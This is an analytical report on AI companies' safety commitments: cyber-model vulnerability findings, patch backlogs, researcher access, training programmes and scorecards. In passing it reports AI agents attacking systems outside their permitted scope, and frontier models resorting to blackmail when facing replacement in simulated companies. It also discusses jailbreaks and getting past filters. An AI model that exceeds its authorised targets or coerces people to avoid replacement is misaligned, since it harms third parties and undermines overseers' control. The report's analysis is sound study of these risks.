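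The 948 figure is for working exploits, so it is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious lines of code. An attacker can use these exploits only after getting onto a machine as an ordinary user, but they then give the attacker full control. This makes them most dangerous on shared servers or in combination with another flaw. The other 360 flaws were already known, yet the agents could apparently still exploit them in a mid-October version of the kernel, so discovering the flaws had not been enough to protect people using that version.

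OpenAI put the cost of the Linux search at about $1.21 million in API charges. That is roughly $1,280 for each exploitable flaw, or $2,060 for each new one. The maintainers have to fix every flaw, although an attacker with an equally good model might need only one.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* points out that outsiders have verified little of this so far. The Firefox results have the best outside support. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, told Help Net Security (*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026) that the model had found serious flaws even after several earlier AI models had examined the code.

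Reports differ on how many of the flaws have fixes. Hardwareluxx reports that Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the Firefox flaws. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing the news site CyberScoop, says the owners had patched all the flaws. That claim conflicts, at least for Linux, with OpenAI's count of 61 fixes after ten days.

A model this capable also has to stay on the systems its user is allowed to test, which OpenAI's agents failed to do when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI ran a test with a tempting target outside the permitted area. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Even at the lower rate, a single successful attack on a real company could do serious damage.

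### Found, disclosed and patched

Finding a software flaw helps the public only if someone confirms that it is real and discloses it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers release a patch, and users install it. Announcements tend to lead with the number of flaws found, which is larger than the number confirmed, disclosed or patched.

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. It doesn't include what Glasswing partners find in their own products. The counts for 2 November 2026 were:

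| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they received, or less than 2% of all the candidates. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, sometimes at a maintainer's request, so some of them are probably false alarms. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. It may count some fixes that were already under way, because its *About this dashboard* defines a finding as patched if a fix landed after the report.

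Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard showed 421 patches and 26,153 candidates when the project was nearly five months old. Over roughly the next two months, maintainers added 208 patches while Anthropic's models added almost 12,000 candidates. At about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to patch the 4,458 reported findings that had no known fix, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The pace could improve, though, and some of those findings don't need a patch.

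Garrity also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. Its detailed ledger listed 202 fixed findings, fewer than the 247 marked as withdrawn or duplicate. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone could repeat these comparisons using Anthropic's pages.

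The disagreement is partly about what counts as a vulnerability. An outside firm can confirm that a bug exists, but the maintainer knows whether an attacker could reach it. Garrity cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl. The project received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

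Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Many popular projects depend on very few people. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. A volunteer who gets 50 reports has to read them all to find the five that matter.

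Owners with paid staff can fix vulnerabilities much faster. In May, Anthropic said that companies had used its scanning tool to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, so the ability to act on findings seems to matter at least as much as having the most powerful model.

OpenAI founded Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits to help open-source projects fix security flaws. It pays security researchers to remove duplicate reports, confirm the flaws and test the patches before maintainers see them. More than 30 projects had signed up by June, including curl and Python. In the first five days, the researchers found hundreds of issues to review and the projects accepted dozens of patches. This is probably a better use of money than scanning more code, but it works only as long as OpenAI keeps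 paying the researchers.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes for the kernel were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". But ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* also cites Google figures showing that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month more than doubled during 2026, and that the number attackers exploited rose similarly. Linux has many more contributors than most projects, so even if the kernel is catching up, a library that two people maintain in their spare time may not be.

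### Access for safety researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for researchers who study the models themselves, which mainly provide credits. Anthropic has used its External Researcher Access Program to support the development of benchmarks. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has typically offered up to $1,000 per project. OpenAI also mentions in its 2025 update that it used the programme to let outsiders test a tool for detecting AI-generated images.

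At Mythos Preview's price, $1,000 buys eight million output tokens. If each answer took 1,000 tokens, a researcher could run the 1,010 FORTRESS prompts nearly eight times, ignoring input costs. The same money might cover only a few tasks in which an agent uses tools for hours, and those are the tasks most likely to expose the behaviour that worried people in the Hugging Face case.

Credits also leave the developer's filters in place, which can hide what the model would do without them. Suppose one model answers 20% of harmful requests, and a filter stops 95% of those answers. Another model answers 2%, and its filter stops half. Someone with ordinary access would get answers to 1% of harmful requests from either model. If an attacker found a way past both filters, the first model would answer ten times as many harmful requests as the second. A researcher can measure that difference only if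 the developer turns the filters off.

Outsiders can also repeat the worst-case fine-tuning test that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because its weights are public. They would need the developer's permission and help to run the same test on a closed model.

Vetted access doesn't provide this. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, users of that tier can't fine-tune the model, so a company can have OpenAI's best hacking model and still be unable to do a basic safety experiment on it. Anthropic's verification programme changes only the safeguards on hacking, so it doesn't help a biologist who wants to test whether a model reveals dangerous knowledge.

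Developers have good reasons to be careful with deeper access, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and detailed information about its internal calculations could help a competitor copy it. Developers can reduce both risks by having researchers work on the developer's servers and limiting what the researchers take away. OpenAI has worked with the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and in December 2024 it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. Early access at least gives the developer time to act on findings before release, provided that researchers get more than a few days.

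### Public computing schemes

Researchers can use open-weight models without a developer's permission, but they need hardware to run them. A model that takes up 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, like the compressed version of Inkling, needs at least eight processors with 80 gigabytes each. At a hypothetical price of $3 per processor per hour, a $10,000 cloud credit would run it for about 17 days. That is enough for many experiments on the model's internal calculations, though retraining it would usually need far more hardware.

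Governments have set up schemes to share such costs with companies. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. It began with about £15 million, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. Applicants deal with the Institute, so a developer doesn't decide alone who gets money for research that could reflect badly on its model.

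The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give academics computing and data that their universities couldn't afford. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits to use its models for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Researchers can end up using much less than the pledged amounts, particularly if a credit expires before a university has hired anyone to work on the project.

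The resource mostly supports AI research in general. A chemist who uses the processors to design batteries may do valuable work without making any model safer. A company that counts its contribution as a safety commitment should therefore report how much of it went to safety projects.

### Who decides, and who can criticise

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and earn money from the same arrangement. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with early access can find flaws and build products that its competitors can't match.

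Someone has to check the applicants, and the developer knows the model best. Anthropic's criteria are specific enough for a company to prepare for them. But a rejected applicant's only option is to reapply after seven days, since the published rules include no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Anthropic suggested at the launch of Glasswing that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work. Such a body could start by hearing appeals.

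A developer has a greater conflict of interest when it supports safety researchers than when it supports defenders. Anthropic looks good when a defender fixes a bug with Claude, but research showing that Claude helps people make weapons could hurt its reputation. A developer could favour friendly researchers by funding topics that are unlikely to embarrass it, without rejecting anyone for being critical.

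Terms of use can also discourage critical work. Developers generally forbid people to get around their safeguards, which is what researchers do when they test a jailbreak. A researcher may lose an account halfway through a project or worry about a lawsuit. In 2024 a group of AI researchers published an open letter asking developers for a safe harbour, a commitment not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith.

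Developers reasonably object that criminals would claim to be researchers too. They can respond to this by attaching conditions to the promise, such as requiring researchers to register beforehand, avoid harming real people and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. The security industry has used similar rules for years to protect people who look for software bugs. Developers should also give up any right to approve researchers' conclusions, because a researcher who needs permission to publish bad news isn't independent.

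### Lock-in and small defenders

Credits can tie recipients to one provider. A utility might spend six months of free credit building its security work around Daybreak, then find that switching to another company's model means starting again. OpenAI would gain a paying customer when the credit ran out. Patches don't create this dependence, since a fixed program stays fixed whichever model found the flaw.

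Donations avoid the problem, and cloud credits reduce it because a researcher can run several models on the same rented machines. A developer that wants to offer only its own products could still help by letting recipients export their tests and instructions in a format that works elsewhere. Defenders would still be wise to keep an alternative ready, as Hugging Face advised.

Small defenders have difficulty getting access at all. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, when Project Glasswing had about 200 members. Defense Access has since improved access by opening to individuals with an ordinary paid subscription, but the higher tiers are still hard to reach. To qualify, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified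 testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work.

According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model. OpenAI's own 2.0% figure supports their complaint for advanced work. However, a small town's IT department rarely needs to write exploits and is more likely to need help deciding which of 300 overdue updates to install first.

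Both companies also let security firms build their models into products for the firms' customers. In August Anthropic argued that this is safer than direct access, because a customer might get a suggested patch but can't ask for an attack. This arrangement also suits small organisations, which often already buy their security from a supplier. But they will depend on that supplier's prices and its willingness to serve customers who can't pay much.

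### Wider access and misuse

Each new account is another that a criminal could steal or obtain by lying. If the chance of this is 0.1% per year for each account, independently of the others, then the chance that a criminal gets at least one of *n* accounts in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 18% for 200 accounts and 86% for 2,000.

Better security can make up for some of this. If hardware keys and identity checks cut the chance to 0.01% per account, the risk with 2,000 accounts falls back to 18%. But with 200,000 accounts, criminals would still get into about 20 a year at that rate. Vetting alone therefore can't make it safe to give the most dangerous capabilities to everyone who has a legitimate use for them.

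The harm also depends on what a criminal can do with each account and for how long. Monitoring can let the developer cut off their access within hours. The tiers also limit the harm, since a stolen Defense Access account should be less useful for attacks than a Red Team one.

Restricting users to finished outputs reduces the danger further but doesn't remove it, because a suggested patch reveals where the flaw is. Anthropic's tool is for scanning code that the customer owns. But anyone can copy open-source code, so an attacker could upload a popular library, receive the patch and write an exploit before the maintainers release a fix.

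Keeping access narrow also has a drawback. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If that is right, restricting access gives extra time to prepare only to defenders who already have it. The case for widening access is therefore strongest for people who can patch widely used software, and weaker for those who would only add to the backlog of reports.

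## Skills training

Model access is of little use to a water utility whose staff don't know how to use it, so developers also pay for training. Companies describe very different programs as training in safe or responsible AI. Literacy courses teach workers, teachers and the general public to use AI tools. Practical safety courses teach people who run AI systems to write a moderation policy, test a model or limit what an agent can do. Research fellowships pay people to learn AI safety research by doing it. A company could cite any of these under the education clause of the White House commitments, but they reduce harm in different ways, if they reduce it at all.

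### Literacy courses

A literacy course can prevent harm only if learners learn something about the limits of AI, remember it when it matters and act on it. An office worker might learn that chatbots invent legal cases, look up a citation before sending a letter to a client, and find that the case doesn't exist. The step from knowing to acting is probably the weakest, because the worker may have taken the course months ago and may be in a hurry.

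Training can also increase use, which creates more opportunities for error. Suppose a worker asks a chatbot 100 questions a month, 5% of the answers contain a serious error, and the worker properly checks half of the answers. On average, 2.5 errors a month get through. If the worker checks 70% of answers after a course, that falls to 1.5. But if the worker also starts asking 200 questions a month, it rises to 3, which is more than before the course. The course might still be worthwhile, since the worker gets more out of the chatbot.

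OpenAI Academy, a free training programme, began in September 2024 and at first served mainly developers and organisations working on local problems. In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) added a public website to help people use AI "more effectively and responsibly". After two years the Academy had held more than 250 events, and more than 4 million people had engaged with its content, according to *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026). It now also trains staff at schools and community groups to lead workshops once they pass an assessment.

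OpenAI is also the founding partner of a teachers' academy run with the American Federation of Teachers, a union. The academy aims to train 400,000 schoolteachers, about one in ten in the United States, over five years. OpenAI promised it $10 million, or $25 per teacher, so the academy will need other funders or very cheap courses.

In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) set a larger target, saying it would help 20 million people earn an AI credential within two years. It also pledged more than $4 billion over five years to schools, colleges and non-profits, partly in cash and partly in AI and cloud technology, the kind of product it sells. THE Journal's *Microsoft Offers AI Community for Educators with 'Elevate' Program* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company still gave itself "the next two years" to reach 20 million. Taken literally, this moved the deadline from July 2027 to January 2028.

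Microsoft has also promised to train 1 million people in the United Arab Emirates. In an update that November, Microsoft (2025) reported "significant progress" through programmes that "will equip" more than 250,000 students and educational staff and 55,000 government employees. Both figures refer to people Microsoft planned to train.

### OpenAI's 10 million certificates

OpenAI's best-known training target is to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* (Simo, 2025) announced the target in September 2025 as part of OpenAI's support for the White House's work on AI literacy. A month later, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its certifications would help 10 million Americans "improve their AI skills", which is an easier target because people can improve without being certified. It also wrote that OpenAI Academy had reached 2 million "Americans", where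 Simo had written 2 million "people". In December, OpenAI went back to "certify".

OpenAI also uses that word for two qualifications. OpenAI (2025) said in December that learners who complete AI Foundations, a course inside ChatGPT, earn a course certificate, while further courses and a hands-on project lead to full certification. Nayak, testifying to Congress for OpenAI, said the full version shows that people can apply AI at work, "not just that they have been exposed to the technology". OpenAI did not specify in the December announcement which qualification counts towards the 10 million.

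Even with a clear definition, many people who sign up for a course might not go on to work more safely. The numbers below are invented to show how quickly a large total can shrink.

| Measure | People (invented) | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 10,000,000 | Sign-up records |
| Completed the course | 4,000,000 | Course records |
| Passed a test of the skill | 3,000,000 | Test scores |
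| Check AI answers more often six months later | 600,000 | Observation of their work |
| Would not have done so without the course | 300,000 | A similar group without training |

The Academy's 4 million people may include some who never enrolled in a course, since people can engage with its content without enrolling. Its badges are better evidence of skill. *OpenAI Academy Adds Four Role-Based Learning Paths* (Blake, 2026) reports that learners must score at least 80% on an assessment to earn one. But people who already had the skill can also pass, so OpenAI would need to test learners before the course to find out what it taught them.

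The value of a pass mark also depends on how easily learners can pass the test by guessing. On a quiz with ten questions and four possible answers to each, a learner who knows six answers and guesses the other four has about a 26% chance of scoring at least eight. With three attempts at equally hard quizzes, the chance of reaching that score at least once is about 60%. ETS, a testing organisation, is helping OpenAI with its courses and certifications, so the real assessments may well be harder to pass by luck.

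None of these scores would show whether anyone's work had changed. More than 350 educators at one school in Bangalore have completed OpenAI's course for teachers, according to The New Indian Express' *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally*. Raghav Gupta, who runs OpenAI's education work in India, told the newspaper that what matters is whether students learn better, "not how much AI gets used". He said it was too early to assess the long-term effect of the company's larger university partnerships there.

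### A safeguard or a way to find customers

People will use chatbots at work with or without training. Filters can't catch every plausible wrong answer, and the user is often the last person who could notice the mistake. Gupta expects AI literacy to be mainly about judgement by 2030, and wants students to question answers and verify claims. These habits would work with any company's model, including an open-weight one that nobody monitors, which is a good argument for teaching them. It also explains why OpenAI listed its academies and teacher training in an update on its safety commitments.

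These courses also help OpenAI sell its products. The Academy hosts a community of 8,641 "Champions". OpenAI's *Champions* describes them as people in customer organisations "who influence AI adoption". Simo writes that most of the companies OpenAI talks to want employees who know how to use "our tools".

OpenWorks, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, goes further by paying local experts up to $8,000 a month to spend four days working with small businesses and give one workshop, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pagará hasta USD 8.000 al mes a quienes enseñen ChatGPT* (2026). The help is free, and each business gets three months of ChatGPT Business, but OpenAI has not explained what happens after that. One vegetable grower estimated that the reply rate for his emails to restaurants rose from 20% to 75%. This is a business benefit, not a safety result, and OpenAI's *OpenWorks* presents the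 programme as a way to save time and money and grow a business.

A course's content is a better guide to its safety value than its sponsor's motive. Lessons on checking answers, protecting private data and recognising when not to use a chatbot could reasonably count as safety training, unlike a lesson on writing sales emails from the same academy. If a company reports only its total number of learners, readers cannot tell how many received safety training.

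### Practical safety skills

Training people who run AI systems can reduce harm more directly, because they often control the safeguards. A moderator who rewrites a bad policy can improve every later decision a guard model makes using that policy.

In OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, ROOST and OpenAI teach readers how to write a policy for the model. They divide a policy into four parts: instructions for the model, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and borderline examples. A video game forum that wants to ban cheating might first write, "Posts about cheats are generally not allowed." The guide advises against words like "generally" because they leave the exceptions unclear. The staff could instead define a cheat as software that gives a player an unfair advantage, prohibit posts that sell or link to one, and allow news reports about banned players.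 They could have a human moderator review the kinds of posts they can't classify in advance.

A more detailed policy isn't always better. The guide says the model can give reasonable answers with a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page, works best. Adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduces accuracy, so a forum with rules on cheating, insults and fraud may get better results by checking each one separately, although this takes more computing.

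When ROOST launched its Model Community, which is open to everyone, it did not announce targets for the number of members, trained moderators or improved policies. The guide has no enrolment or test either, so there is no record of what its readers learned.

This is a pity, because practical skills are unusually easy to measure. The forum could label 500 posts by hand and run them through gpt-oss-safeguard under its old and new policies. The staff would have to write the new policy without looking at those posts. Suppose the model labels 410 posts correctly under the old policy, and the new policy corrects 50 mistakes but introduces 20, bringing the total to 440. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

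Safety training is more likely to fail when trainees return to work. Someone who has learned to limit an agent's permissions may have a manager who wants the agent to run without interruptions. Policies also go out of date when people invent new cheats. Companies that send staff on safety courses are probably more careful to begin with, so many of those that most need the training miss out.

### Fellowships for safety researchers

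A fellowship works more slowly because the fellow has to learn to do research and find something useful, and then a developer has to act on it. The last step is probably the least reliable, since a developer can ignore findings if acting on them would slow its model or delay its release.

Anthropic planned to start the Anthropic Fellows Program in March 2025 with 10 to 15 fellows, who would work with its researchers for six months. It wanted every fellow to finish with a safety paper as first or joint first author. The fellowship now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part. Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from it. This is below the original aim, though some recent fellows may not have had time to publish. In one earlier cohort, more than 80% produced papers, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

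Some of the work has reached the last step. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few attacks, and Anthropic says this became a key component of its models' safeguards. Others released a method for tracing some of the internal steps a model takes to produce an answer, which researchers elsewhere can use on the models it supports. Fellows also tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Anthropic chose these examples, but outsiders can read the research, so it is better evidence than the number of people who took a course.

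Training fellows is also expensive. Computing costs about $15,000 a month per fellow, or $60,000 over four months, before any stipend. The same sum would cover OpenAI's contribution for 2,400 teachers.

Anthropic benefits too, because over 35% of past fellows have joined it to work on safety full-time. Those researchers may make Claude safer, but they help other developers only if they publish or share their findings. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows into safety jobs elsewhere but doesn't give a number. Many fellows would have entered the field anyway, given how selective such programmes tend to be. If 70 of every 100 fellows end up in safety research and 50 would have done so without the fellowship, the programme has added 20 researchers. Anthropic could estimate how many would have entered the field anyway by following the careers of applicants it narrowly rejected.

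Some places on the Anthropic Fellows Program may no longer be for safety research. Anthropic once said the programme was meant to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". By September 2026 it also offered tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems, according to USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Work in these fields can make models more capable as easily as it makes them safer, so Anthropic should report the programme's results by track.

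OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is too new to judge. The pilot began on 14 September 2026 and ends on 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, but announced no target for the number of fellows. Fellows get a stipend, mentors, computing support and API credits, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can't do some of the research that requires more than API credits.

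The timing of OpenAI's announcement attracted criticism. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that it came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. A five-month fellowship can't replace a permanent team with access to unreleased models, but it may still produce good research, and independent fellows may be freer to criticise OpenAI.

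### Evidence that training changes behaviour

Simo concedes that retraining programmes have "a mixed record" and have not always led to better jobs or higher wages. She argues that OpenAI's will do better because employers help to shape them and because they teach more than click-through courses do. In December 2025 OpenAI also cited research that workers with AI skills earn about 50% more than those without. That comparison doesn't address safety, and it doesn't show how a course would affect pay, because people with AI skills may also have more education or work in richer industries.

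The published results of OpenAI Academy, Microsoft Elevate and the Anthropic fellowship are counts of people, events and papers. They don't compare participants with similar people who had no training, so they can't be used to estimate how much effect any of the three programs had.

A literacy programme could run such a comparison cheaply by choosing at random who takes the course now and who waits. Some months later, it would give both groups a realistic task in which the AI's answer contains a planted error, and count how many people catch it. If half of the untrained group catch the error, the organisers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%, and about 1,560 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an improvement to 55%.

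OpenAI already runs events large enough for a randomized trial. More than 1,600 teachers and school leaders attended its AI Skills Jam in eight American cities. If OpenAI had asked a random half of them to wait for a later session, it could probably have detected a difference of about seven percentage points between the two groups. Those who waited could still have had the training, and OpenAI would have learned whether the training was worth offering to the next million people.

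## How to judge a commitment against its stated goal

Counts of learners, downloads and software flaws measure a programme's activity, but an active programme can still miss its goal. A fair assessment starts from the goal the company chose. OpenAI presented OpenWorks as a way for small businesses to save time and money, so it would be unfair to fault it for not preventing cyberattacks. Project Glasswing did have a safety goal, as Anthropic hoped it would "enable a permanent advantage for defenders", according to Aydogan's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* (2026). The number of flaws its partners found is relevant to that goal but can't show whether they reached it.

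### Six questions

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the company promise? | The dated text, with any quantities and deadlines | Anyone who kept a copy |
| Did it deliver? | Payments, published files, open accounts | The company and the recipients |
| Did people use it for the stated purpose? | Usage records, project reports | Mostly the recipients |
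| Did the intended outcome follow? | Attacks, errors or injuries before and after | Victims, software maintainers, public agencies |
| How much of it was additional? | Earlier plans and budgets, a comparison group | Mostly the company |
| What harm or commercial gain came with it? | Reports of misuse, sales to recipients | The company, victims, the police |

Companies revise their promises. OpenAI's training target changed within a month from certifying 10 million Americans to helping them improve their skills, and Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on what its competitors do. An assessor therefore needs a dated copy of each promise, because a company could keep almost any promise by rewriting it if only the latest wording counted.

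Delivery is usually easy to check once the assessor has decided what counts. A company might announce $50 million in credits, issue $30 million and see recipients use $10 million. It could truthfully publish any of the three figures.

Evidence of use is harder to get. A developer can see how many tokens a researcher's account uses, but often not what the work is for. If it releases an open-weight guard model, it can't even see how much the model is used and would have to ask platforms.

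Outcomes are harder still to judge, because serious harm is rare and has many causes, so assessors often rely on benchmark scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and social shortcomings. It recommends that designers identify what their benchmarks can and cannot measure, and connect the scores to the world outside the test.

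Comparing the roughly 50 partners that joined Project Glasswing in April 2026 with the roughly 150 that joined in June is a possible way to estimate the project's additional effect. In an invented example, the early partners go from fixing 20 serious flaws a month each to fixing 80 between those dates, while the later ones, without Mythos Preview, go from 20 to 35, perhaps because other tools improved. About 15 of the early partners' 60 extra fixes would then have been likely anyway, leaving 45 to credit to the project. The real comparison would be rough, since the early partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which have far more security staff than a water utility.

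Commercial gain is mainly a clue to what the company would have done anyway. For example, when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it also launched Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches.

### From 10 million dollars to 1.2 million

Suppose that a company promises $10 million in credits for safety research. All the figures here are invented.

| Step | Share of the previous amount | Amount left |
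|---|---|---|
| Credits announced | – | $10 million |
| Credits issued | 60% | $6 million |
| Spent on safety work | 50% | $3 million |
| Would not have happened otherwise | 40% | $1.2 million |

The promise therefore led to 12 cents of additional safety work for every dollar in the headline. The 60% would come from the company's records, but the other two shares would be estimates. If the share spent on safety could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and the additional share from 20% to 60%, the additional safety work could be worth as little as $0.48 million or as much as $2.16 million. Learning that the additional share was exactly 40% would narrow this range to between $0.96 million and $1.44 million, while learning that exactly half went to safety work would narrow it only to between $0.6 million and $1.8 million. The company should therefore put more effort into learning what its researchers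 would have done without the credits.

The $1.2 million still measures only the work that the credits paid for, not the harm that the work prevented. Half of it might go to a team that confirms a known jailbreak on five more models. The other half might go to a team that finds a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and three developers might then adopt that method. The two projects cost the same, but only the second is likely to have protected many people. A project could even cause harm if criminals copy an attack that researchers publish.

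To estimate harm prevented, an assessor would also need to know how likely the work was to produce something usable, whether developers acted on it, and what harm would have occurred if they hadn't. Spending records don't show any of this, or what the researchers gave up. If someone put aside another safety project to take the credits, part of the $1.2 million went to replacing work that might have been just as useful.

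### The score sheet for the White House commitments

Most published assessments deal mainly with the first two questions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that follow the commitments' wording. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met that indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

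| Commitment | Average | OpenAI | Anthropic | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Society's greatest challenges, including education | 35% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 83% | 80% | 13% |

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. The study contains two averages for model weight security because it scores Palantir at 0% in the text and 100% in the detailed results. Both averages are lower than that of any other commitment.

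Companies did best on promises to the wider ecosystem when joining a group was enough to earn the point. All 16 got a point for belonging to a forum that develops shared standards, because all were members of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Only seven got the point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

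At least seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, got the point for supporting education and training, but none got the one for helping citizens understand the technology. OpenAI opened its Academy's public website the following March, which was too late to count toward its score.

Anthropic came second overall but scored zero on the commitment about society's greatest challenges, which includes education. The scores for each commitment are therefore more useful than the totals for judging which companies help outsiders.

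Small differences between totals also mean little. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of their 480 judgements, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people awarding points at random, each at the average rate of 53%, would agree about half the time. The researchers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, while Google finished one point ahead of Microsoft.

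In the same study, the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, some of the highest scores reflect things the companies would have done without signing.

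### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than promises to governments. For the summer 2026 edition, the Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, up to 3 June. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

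| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The Institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its tables. The C fits a score just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

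The Index provides little evidence on ecosystem-level commitments. Only one of its 37 indicators directly covers support for outside safety researchers, through funding, mentoring or access to models. A few others are related, such as reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies. A donor therefore couldn't tell from Anthropic's grade whether the company's fellowship is worth copying.

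### What the two assessments measure

Both assessments depend heavily on what companies disclose. A zero from Wang and colleagues means they found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret protection for its weights would score the same as one with none. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are true. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. Reviewers had serious complaints about xAI's conduct, but not returning the survey may also have lowered its ranking.

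Yes-or-no scoring also ignores scale, so running one workshop can count as much as training a million people, and it can overlook conduct that works against the goal. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The totals then combine very different things, so a company's rank can depend on how they are weighted. Wang and colleagues count seven indicators for public reporting and only two for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Google scores higher than Microsoft (76.7% to 73.3%) if every indicator counts equally, but lower (72% to 74%) if every commitment does. The Index lets each expert decide how to weight the indicators within a domain, then averages the six domains. The experts' individual grades are confidential,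 so readers can't check whether the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is larger than the disagreements among the experts.

Neither assessment measures outcomes well, and the White House study isn't designed to. The Index's current harms domain includes benchmark results and a record of serious incidents, but one of the Index's reviewers called this "not a fully representative assessment". One of its benchmarks includes HarmBench, which Stanford AIMS Lab lists as saturated.

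Still, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published safety framework and rank behind Meta overall, rank ahead of it on current harms. A company's documents and its products can apparently get quite different marks. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the grades are averages of expert opinion, not the result of an independent audit of working systems.

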